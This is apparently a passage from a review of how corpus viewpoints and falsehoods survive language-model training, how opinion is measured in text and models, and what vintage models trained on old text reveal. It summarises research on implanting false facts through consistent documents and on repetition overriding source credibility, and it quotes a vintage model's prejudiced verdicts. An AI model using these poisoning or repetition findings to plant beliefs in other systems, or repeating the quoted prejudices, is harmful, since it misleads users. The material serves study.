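Most claims in a corpus come without a warning or a source with a known track record. A model is just trained on contradictory versions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked which version training favours when the true and false versions are equally common.

He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as factoring and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule.

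A common way to test such a model is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many possible errors. Suppose that a wrong answer can take ten forms. A model that only copies the frequencies in its corpus gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it "prefers" the truth in every comparison without favouring it at all. Krestnikov instead used

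share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong answers)

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long, because shorter texts get higher probabilities whether or not they are correct. The smallest models have low figures in the middle column because some of their probability goes to wrong answers that never occurred in the corpus, not because they favor errors. At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct answer 59% probability against random errors, which is a modest advantage. The one-to-one comparison would have put it at 78%. Correct answers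 have no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size.

The title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov no longer regards as established. A model can be seen as compressing its corpus, and random errors are hard to compress because each has to be memorised separately, whereas a rule needs storing only once. If that were the cause, the model should favour the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated. When he increased the number of constants in a rule from 1 to 64, the old measure rose from 56% to 72%, but the share over all wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The apparent effect had come from the model's uncertainty about which error to expect. He withdrew a second experiment for the same reason.

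Predictability did make a difference. In experiments with larger models, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers the same and changed only the method of selecting among them for the corpus.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share, 474 million parameters | Share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
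| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

When the model could learn which error was coming, the correct answer fell below an even share. This may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false system, since the correct answer still got 65% when compared only with the wrong answer the corpus would have used.

These results suggest that an organised viewpoint will survive training much better than scattered mistakes. If a hundred people misremember the date of the Harl flood, their errors differ and nothing in the text predicts them. But a model that has inferred that a writer belongs to a party whose members all blame the council can predict the blame. Once a false system is consistent, its survival depends on how common it is. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of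 pairs. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90% of pairs.

Slocum and colleagues found something similar using a different method. Keeping documents consistent with each other and stating the claim directly did far more to implant a false fact than making the writing realistic. Using many kinds of document made the models apply the false fact more widely in their reasoning. People who run propaganda campaigns already try to make their material consistent, direct and varied.

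Krestnikov's results call for some caution. For one of his consistent rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, models favored the correct answer, with a share of 55.6%, and he can't say why. His models are also tiny, and their corpora contain little besides the disputed problems, whereas a false doctrine in a real corpus has to coexist with maps, budgets and the testimony of its opponents. He repeated the test on Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models showed no preference for the originals, but they had been trained on little else.

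### Mistaking a belief for a claim to check

Models sometimes ignore an attribution even when it is in the prompt. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's stated belief if it was false than if it was true. Many corrected the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that ...", the same models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% for older models.

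*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) examined the first-person failure in ten open models, using 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing an attitude. Every question had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the right answer was always yes. With "believe", models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". For "seriously doubt" it was −14 points, meaning that models were more likely to confirm the user's doubt when X was false.

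These models were apparently answering whether X is true, not the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of the answers checked the fact. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, and the others were right 76% of the time. An added instruction changed the results greatly. The table gives accuracy on false claims.

| Wording | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to |
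|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the models can evidently distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true when they read it. Their failure is nearly the reverse of the one in *Negation Neglect*, where the model came to treat a claim as true although the text said it was false. In this case, the model rejects the claim so readily that it fails to account for who holds it. A good score on a belief-and-fact benchmark therefore doesn't indicate what a model would have learned from the same sentences in training.

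### Repetition against authority

Assistants that search the web often have to answer from several sources that disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so that the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail. The researchers measured how far a model's probability for one answer shifted when they attributed the tables to sources:

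source preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

The sources were also invented, so a preference for a particular real newspaper can't explain the results. Models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

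Repetition was enough to overturn this ranking. When the prompt contained the same table twice from one social media user and the government's table once, every model switched to the user's version, with an average change of 30 points. When the two copies came from different users, the change was 34 points, so a second source added little beyond the repetition. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the change was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version. People are also more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before.

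Telling models to weigh the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When a government agency and an unnamed source disagreed, this combination removed 79% of the effect of repetition and kept 73% of the original preference for the agency. It makes the model more consistent about which sources it trusts, but a trusted source, including a government agency, can still repeat a false claim.

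## How viewpoint is measured in a corpus and in a model

To find out how much of a corpus's viewpoint a model has picked up, researchers have to measure the viewpoint in the text and in the model, then show that the text caused what they found in the model. Each step uses different methods, and each method has its own weaknesses.

### Counting opinion in text

The oldest approach is to find *private states* in text, meaning opinions, beliefs, feelings and other states that other people can't observe directly. *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* (Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie, 2004) describes a scheme for marking them by hand, which annotators applied to 10,000 sentences from the world press. They marked words that name a private state ("fears"), reports of speech that convey one, and phrases that reveal one without naming it, such as "daylight robbery" for an election.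 For each, they recorded whose state it was, how strong it was, and whether it was positive or negative.

The scheme required annotators to label each "said" by what followed it, because the verb can introduce a fact ("the council said forty families left") or an opinion ("the council said the complaint was absurd"). Annotators also recorded the chain of sources. In "Residents fear another flood, the council said", the writer reports what the council said about the residents' fear.

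Trained people can label opinion in text fairly consistently. *Annotating Opinions in the World Press* (Wilson and Wiebe, 2003) reports a kappa of 0.81 among three annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In an earlier study, judges who labelled whole sentences as subjective or objective reached 0.69, which rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped the 30% of sentences the judges were least sure about. The annotators rated 73% of the objective news articles as easy and 89% of the editorials as difficult, so the method is hardest to apply to texts with the most opinion.

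Software now does much of the work of measuring viewpoint. The fact-checking tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a classifier that scores each sentence for subjectivity and gives the whole text a percentage. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of subjective sentences it finds with the share of sentences it flags that are in fact subjective, is 0.78 in English, 0.74 in German and 0.87 in Turkish. Comparing the percentages across languages is risky because, as *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) points out, languages signal subjectivity through different verb forms, word orders and conventions, and many have little labelled text to train on.

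A low percentage doesn't make a text neutral either, since a report that leaves out the unrepaired flood wall can score zero.

### Which side a text is on

A stance classifier takes a text and a target, such as a gun ban, and returns "for", "against" or "neither". A leaning classifier places the text on a political scale without a target. Daffara and colleagues list clues such as one-sided terms ("pro-life"), fixed pairs ("illegal aliens") and hedges ("possibly"). Counting words works poorly for stance because stance depends on how the argument fits together. Counting words can also confuse leaning with subject matter. If one party talks more about farming, a page about tractors may look partisan.

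With outlet ratings, every page gets the rating that experts or readers have given its publisher, so no one has to analyze the text. This method takes little work and is easy to check, but it gives a newspaper's weather forecast the same slant as its editorials. It also doesn't cover blogs and forums, and news made up only 9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

Phrase matching searches the corpus for exact copies of distinctive strings of words from a known source. Long strings rarely match by chance, so audits of state media in training data use them. But the method misses paraphrases, and it counts a page as a match even if the page quotes a slogan to attack it.

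Many researchers now have a language model do the labelling, so the wording of the instructions can affect the measurements. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, though swapping in synonyms made little difference. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a seemingly opposite result, in which 100 wordings, some in Shakespearean prose, hardly changed the measurements. Those wordings changed the text around the task but not the task itself, which may explain the difference. *The signal is the ceiling* also warns that labellers can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing.

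### How a 1% error distorts a 4% share

Every classifier misses some pages and wrongly flags others. The observed rate is therefore the true share times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives

corrected prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 4% of a corpus as political, and it catches 80% of political pages but wrongly flags 1% of neutral ones. The corrected estimate of the political share is (4% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 3.8%.

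That is close to 4% only because the missed pages and the false alarms nearly cancel out. In a corpus of 100,000 pages, the classifier flags about 3,040 political pages and 960 neutral ones, so almost a quarter of the pages it flags aren't political. This distorts anything calculated from them. For example, if the political pages lean left by 3 to 1 and a second classifier labels half the neutral ones left and half right, the measured ratio is only 2.2 to 1.

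The result also depends heavily on an error rate that is hard to pin down:

| False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 0% |

If a researcher checks 300 neutral pages by hand and finds three false alarms, the measured rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The true share of pages expressing the viewpoint could be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.8%, even if the other figures in the calculation are exact. This problem is worse for rarer content, as with the dialect detector that Deas and colleagues used.

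### Asking a model survey questions

The most common way to measure a model's viewpoint is to give it an opinion poll. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave each question to a model and recorded the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They then excluded the option to refuse, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compared them with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

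The comparison uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how many steps it moves along the scale. With N options, the greatest possible distance is N − 1, so

score = average over all questions of [1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Here is an invented question about how much people trust the council to prevent floods.

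| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| People, running total | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 40% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Gap between the totals | 30 | 40 | 15 | 0 |

For an ordered scale, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. Here that sum is 0.85, so the score is 1 − 0.85 ÷ 3, or 0.72.

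In 2023, all nine models tested from OpenAI and AI21 Labs matched the American public's opinions less closely than any of the 60 demographic groups did. Most agreed with the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Base models were closest to moderate, lower-income groups, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthier ones. All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Telling models to answer as a member of a group improved their match with that group only modestly.

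A model can score well without any information about public opinion. On the invented question, giving each option 25% would score 0.90, far better than the model in the table. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an even split on 59 of Pew's economic questions, which would score about 0.81 on OpinionQA's scale. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, the base models of 2023 scored 0.80 to 0.81, and the smallest of them scored highest. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the base models may have seemed close to the public partly because they were uncertain.

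### Speaking for a group and describing it

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether newer base models do more than hedge. They had three pairs of base and post-trained models answer in free text, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the answers into the survey's options. They also asked the models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. An even split across the options has a distance of 0.58.

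| Model pair | Interview answers, base | Interview answers, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Base models were better at producing a realistic spread of answers, while post-trained models were mostly better at describing that spread. Claude Opus 4.6, which only made estimates, did best at 0.27. Base models also kept much of the pattern of which groups differ from which, though the differences were only about 70% as large as in real life. Post-trained models roughly doubled them, which amounts to caricature. A model can therefore describe a population's views accurately and still give an unrepresentative answer when asked for its opinion, so a study has to state which it measured.

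Using a model to sort the free-text answers adds another source of error, since its labels agreed with an expert's at a kappa of only 0.66.

### Other countries and other languages

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Their similarity score is one minus the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical sets of answers and grows as they overlap less. Unlike OpinionQA's measure, this score ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree" and "disagree strongly" as equally far from "agree strongly".

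The study tested one model, from Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking it how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers toward those of Russians, but often too far. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the model's "yes" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians said yes.

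Newer models still have these problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped demographic groups more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had recent models play survey respondents. Giving them the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer to an item by about a quarter of a point. Answers in the two languages had a correlation of 0.89. More reasoning also changed some models' scores, especially those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it didn't consistently make the scores more realistic.

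### Wording, order and format

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked four families of models many versions of the same questions and measured what share of the versions got the most common answer.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
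| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| All changes | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The order of the answer options matters most. It also changes models' answers to factual questions, so much of the instability probably comes from a general tendency to favour certain positions or letters. Answers to opinion questions change more, perhaps because those questions have no correct answer.

Researchers can correct for position in a forced choice between two options by scoring

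log-odds = log(P(support) ÷ P(oppose))

and averaging the result over both orders. Zero means no preference. Suppose that a model gives "support" 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, and their average, 0.49, corresponds to 62% support. If being listed first always adds the same amount, averaging cancels it exactly. Log-odds also distinguish a model that is 60% in favour from one that is 99% in favour, although both would pick the same answer every time.

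This suits base models, which often don't follow instructions. In OpinionQA, some of them put as little as about 30% of their probability, on average, on the answer letters combined. But averaging over both option orders can hide a failure. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, dropped the base version of Mistral Nemo because it chose whichever option came first on every question. Averaging would make such a model look perfectly moderate, even though its choices don't depend on what the options say.

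The viewpoint measured in a model also depends on how the model produces its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. When one of them, Mistral 7B, reasoned before answering and picked its words at random in proportion to their probability, its average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022. When it always picked the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, larger than the difference between any two of the surveyed countries. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

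Libovický also checked whether the models' answers correlate as people's do, for example whether those who want a larger role for religion also tend to want mothers of young children to stay at home. By this measure, the Mistral setup that had matched Americans best was much further from them than any two countries were from each other. Its average answers were right, but its individual "respondents" combined views in ways that real people don't.

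Scores averaged over many questions are steadier than single answers, and they deserve much more trust than a headline based on one striking answer. Santurkar and colleagues got much the same ranking of models after shuffling the answer options, and Aldahoul and colleagues found reasonable agreement (a kappa of about 0.7) between answers to differently worded prompts.

### Compared with whom?

Even if a model's answers are perfectly stable, its political position depends on which people it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a survey of American voters, then placed them on the same scales as the real legislators, justices and voters. The models were spread between the two parties in Congress on the main partisan scale, but compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were well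 to the left of the average strong Democrat.

The ranking of models changed too. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models as a legislator and one of the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. The tasks also differ in their questions and in the role the prompt assigns, so the reference group can't account for all of the change, but whether a model counts as left-leaning depends partly on whom researchers compare it with. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and advise developers against simply maximising the score, since a model that matched the public perfectly would also match its prejudices.

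### Viewpoints without a questionnaire

A survey can find only the viewpoints that its designers put among the options. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, instead let the categories come from human writing. For each of 100 books, they:

1. split 1,000 reader reviews from the website Goodreads into sentences and turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning;
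2. grouped similar sentences into clusters, such as complaints about a slow plot;
3. described each review by how its sentences were spread over the clusters;
4. grouped reviews with a similar spread into five "perspectives".

They then sorted new human reviews and reviews written by models into the same groups.

Gemini 2.5, told to write as various invented people, covered 98% of the sentence clusters. GPT-4.1 covered 41% with a plain prompt and 66% with the invented people. But Gemini's reviews covered only 34% of the five perspectives, and no model covered much more than half with any prompt, whereas new human reviews covered 98%. The models could mention nearly everything that readers mention, but they combined those points in the same few ways. Their reviews were also more positive than people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment of GPT-4.1's reviews from the plain prompt averaged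 0.92, compared with 0.03 for human reviews.

The method requires meaningful clusters. When Majer and colleagues mixed one sentence from another cluster with four from the same cluster, GPT-4.1 identified the odd one out 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, some clusters mixed praise and complaint about the same subject, so a "perspective" in this study is closer to a choice of what to talk about than to a stance. The researchers also chose the number of perspectives, which was five.

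### From correlation to cause

A corpus and a model can favor the same viewpoint without one having caused the other, because the model may have acquired it in post-training. Measuring the corpus can still rule out some explanations. Majer and colleagues estimate that a web crawl used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, including reviews of 77 of the 100 books in their study. A lack of disagreement among readers in the training data therefore can't explain why those models' reviews are so alike.

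Experiments give stronger evidence. In *added pretraining*, researchers train one copy of an existing model on extra text that expresses a certain viewpoint and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. Any difference between the copies that is larger than chance would produce comes from the viewpoint text. Such a difference shows that this kind of text can change a model, but not that it did so in the original training, where it was diluted among trillions of other tokens and may have come much earlier.

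*Retraining from scratch* is a more direct test. Researchers train two models that differ only in whether their corpus included the text being studied. The cost usually restricts them to small models and few runs, as in the register experiments of Myntti and colleagues. Removing text also removes the facts in it, so a fair test has to replace it with text on the same subjects from another viewpoint.

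Tracing tools work backwards from a finished answer. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the published training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match the answer word for word. A match shows that the words were in the corpus, but not that the model got them from that document. The tool also finds nothing when a model expresses a common opinion in new wording.

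*Influence functions* can find documents that share no phrase with the answer. They estimate

influence of a document = change in log P(answer) ÷ small increase in the document's weight in training

without retraining the model. The calculation takes the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters and compares it with the direction that would make the answer more probable, after adjusting for how strongly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place. For large models, every part of this is an approximation, and scoring a whole corpus is so expensive that researchers usually score a smaller set of candidates.

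Both kinds of tracing work better for a rare fact than for a viewpoint. A few pages may account for a model's knowledge of the Harl flood, but a general distrust of councils could come from a million pages, each with an influence too small to distinguish from error. To check a traced cause, researchers would have to remove the whole group of suspected documents, retrain the model and question it again.

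## What models trained only on old text show

The modern web and the print of a century ago differ more than most pairs of corpora, so they suit an experiment that trains models from scratch. A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. If researchers train a modern model with the same architecture and amount of computation, any difference between the two should come mainly from the text. The bird-names experiment only pushed a modern model towards the nineteenth century, whereas a vintage model should have no modern outlook to return to.

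### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, which they released in April. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The corpus stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin on the web corpus FineWeb. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, lists the twin as having the same architecture and amount of training computation.

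The twin did better on average in standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The two models scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. That fits the idea that part of what a model learns holds from every viewpoint, since a sum has the same answer in an old almanac and on a web forum. Vintage models also wrote a few correct one-line Python programs after seeing examples, though their modern counterparts did far better.

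Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly scanned text and differences in subject matter. They estimated that well over a trillion tokens of old text are available. They planned to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in summer 2026, but there was still no sign of it in early December.

### Questions worded for another century

The wording of the tests can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They selected questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion. They had Claude rewrite 2,048 of these in an old-fashioned setting and style, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

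| Model | Accuracy, modern wording | Accuracy, period wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM (text up to 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie (text up to 1930) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The versions in period wording raised the scores of two of the vintage models and lowered those of both modern ones, so they can't simply be easier or harder. The change for talkie was within the margin of error. Qwen3-4B beat talkie by 15 points in modern wording but by less than 2 in period wording. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how closely the test's language resembles the model's training text, even for questions about cooking.

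### Changing only the end date

The corpora of talkie and its twin differ in genre and cleanliness as well as in date. A narrower comparison is between vintage models with different cutoffs. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of such models with 4 billion parameters each. According to Luo and colleagues, the team trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing two of these models could show what the text from the years between their cutoffs added.

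Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, made a comparison of this kind with small models of Classical Chinese. The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrates events year by year. Liu measured how many bits a model needs to predict each character, where more bits mean that the text is more surprising. Dividing by a modern model's figure allows for passages that are hard for any model:

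ratio = (vintage bits ÷ modern bits, events after 1840) ÷ (vintage bits ÷ modern bits, events up to 1820)

For the main model, trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840, this ratio is 1.38 (1.326 ÷ 0.958). Modern general-purpose models score about 1.00. Liu then trained smaller models of identical design on different corpora. Adding later court records to the corpus lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models diverged starting in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

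This is unusually clean evidence that a model learned about particular years from particular documents. But it concerns only which events a corpus covers, not how its writers judged them.

### Sounding like the period

*Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, comes closer to testing viewpoint. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts written between 1831 and 1930, and each specifies the date and kind of source the answer should fit. Many also specify the writer's background, because people in the same period disagreed. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer comes from an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who credited Indians themselves and pointed out that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's memorandum. One wrong answer, from an 1882 colonial government report, treats Macaulay's role as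 decisive.

The first way of scoring checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

| Model | Missing text | Passage by a specified writer | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

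Since talkie scored higher than its twin in every column, it evidently learned something from the old corpus that its twin didn't learn from the web corpus. It is harder to tell how much of that is outlook, because the answers in the first two columns are long enough for style to affect their probability. Modern models can score below chance there because they assign higher probability to modern prose than to real period prose. A model that had learned only how Victorians phrased their sentences would also do well there.

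In the second test, models write their own answers and Claude judges the content. The conversational version of talkie, the vintage model, scored 6.3 on filling in missing text, compared with 93.0 for GPT-6 Astra. On imitating a specified writer, where authentic passages average 90 points, talkie scored 32.9, ahead of GPT-4o at 26.0 but far behind GPT-5.6 at 71.7. Its scores are low partly because it has trouble following complicated instructions, which has little to do with how well it represents the period.

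The commercial models err differently, by exaggerating how the past differed from present-day norms. Women become extremely pious, and characters say "thee" and "thou" where a real nineteenth-century novelist wouldn't have used those words. These passages reflect a modern idea of the nineteenth century. Vintage models weren't trained on text containing that idea, but so far they aren't capable enough for this to be an advantage.

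### What vintage models answer about morals

A stronger test of inherited viewpoint would ask talkie and its twin the same questions about morality, race and the position of women. Anyone can download both models, but no known published study has run this test.

Levine and colleagues warn that their model talkie can produce offensive output. Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. These warnings show that such output occurs, but not how much more often it occurs than in a matched modern model, whose corpus also contains prejudiced text.

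Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came closest to a measurement while preparing the experiment in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete each one many times with a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. For example, talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable".

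Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, and took four of them from a list ranked by how much American opinion had moved, so the result of 10 out of 12 isn't an estimate of how far the two models differ on morals in general. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and training, as well as in the date of its text. In trials, GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 answers before the researchers limited it to two options.

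They compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest polls on the eight questions that came from Gallup. The verdicts leaned the same way as the polls on five of them. But Gallup first asked those questions between 1936 and 1969, so a mismatch could mean either that public opinion changed after 1930 or that talkie never reflected it.

### Bad scans and later text

Text from 1930 was published on paper, so a vintage corpus depends on software that turns page images into text. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on conventional scans with models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. With equal computation, the models trained on scans learned 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. In Kocur's Polish corpus, 45% of the passages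 sampled for checking were too damaged to correct. Talkie's twin was trained on text that was digital from the start, so differences between the two models may partly reflect transcription damage.

Later writing also gets into the corpus. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The current one has learned some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. One cause is that library catalogues may date a journal by the year it began, so every later volume passes the date filter. Luo and colleagues traced a TypewriterLM answer about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a source misdated in this way. Liu's first attempt made worse errors because it dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended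 in 557.

Such leaks look rare when researchers ask models about events. Luo and colleagues questioned several vintage models about 1,744 events, and no model showed real knowledge of more than 0.9% of those after its cutoff. However, the best version of TypewriterLM could explain and date only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. A model that recalls so little of what its corpus was meant to contain will also fail to recall most of the later material that leaked in. The test is more informative for talkie, which scored 34.5% on events before its cutoff.

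Leaked opinions are harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Kocur's filters search for words such as "gestapo" and for years after 1918, but a leaked sentence approving of women in high office may contain neither.

### Modern judges for an old voice

To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers derived from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

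Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, not whether its opinions were acceptable, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie still picked up modern habits. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, and Levine and colleagues accept that AI feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing each training answer to use only words from its historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". But Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep, so the choice of what to ask is still partly modern.

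The base model is therefore better suited to studying inherited viewpoint. Yakura and colleagues say in one place that their version of talkie was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not, so it is unclear whether Claude's preferences could have affected the moral verdicts they collected.

### Print and belief

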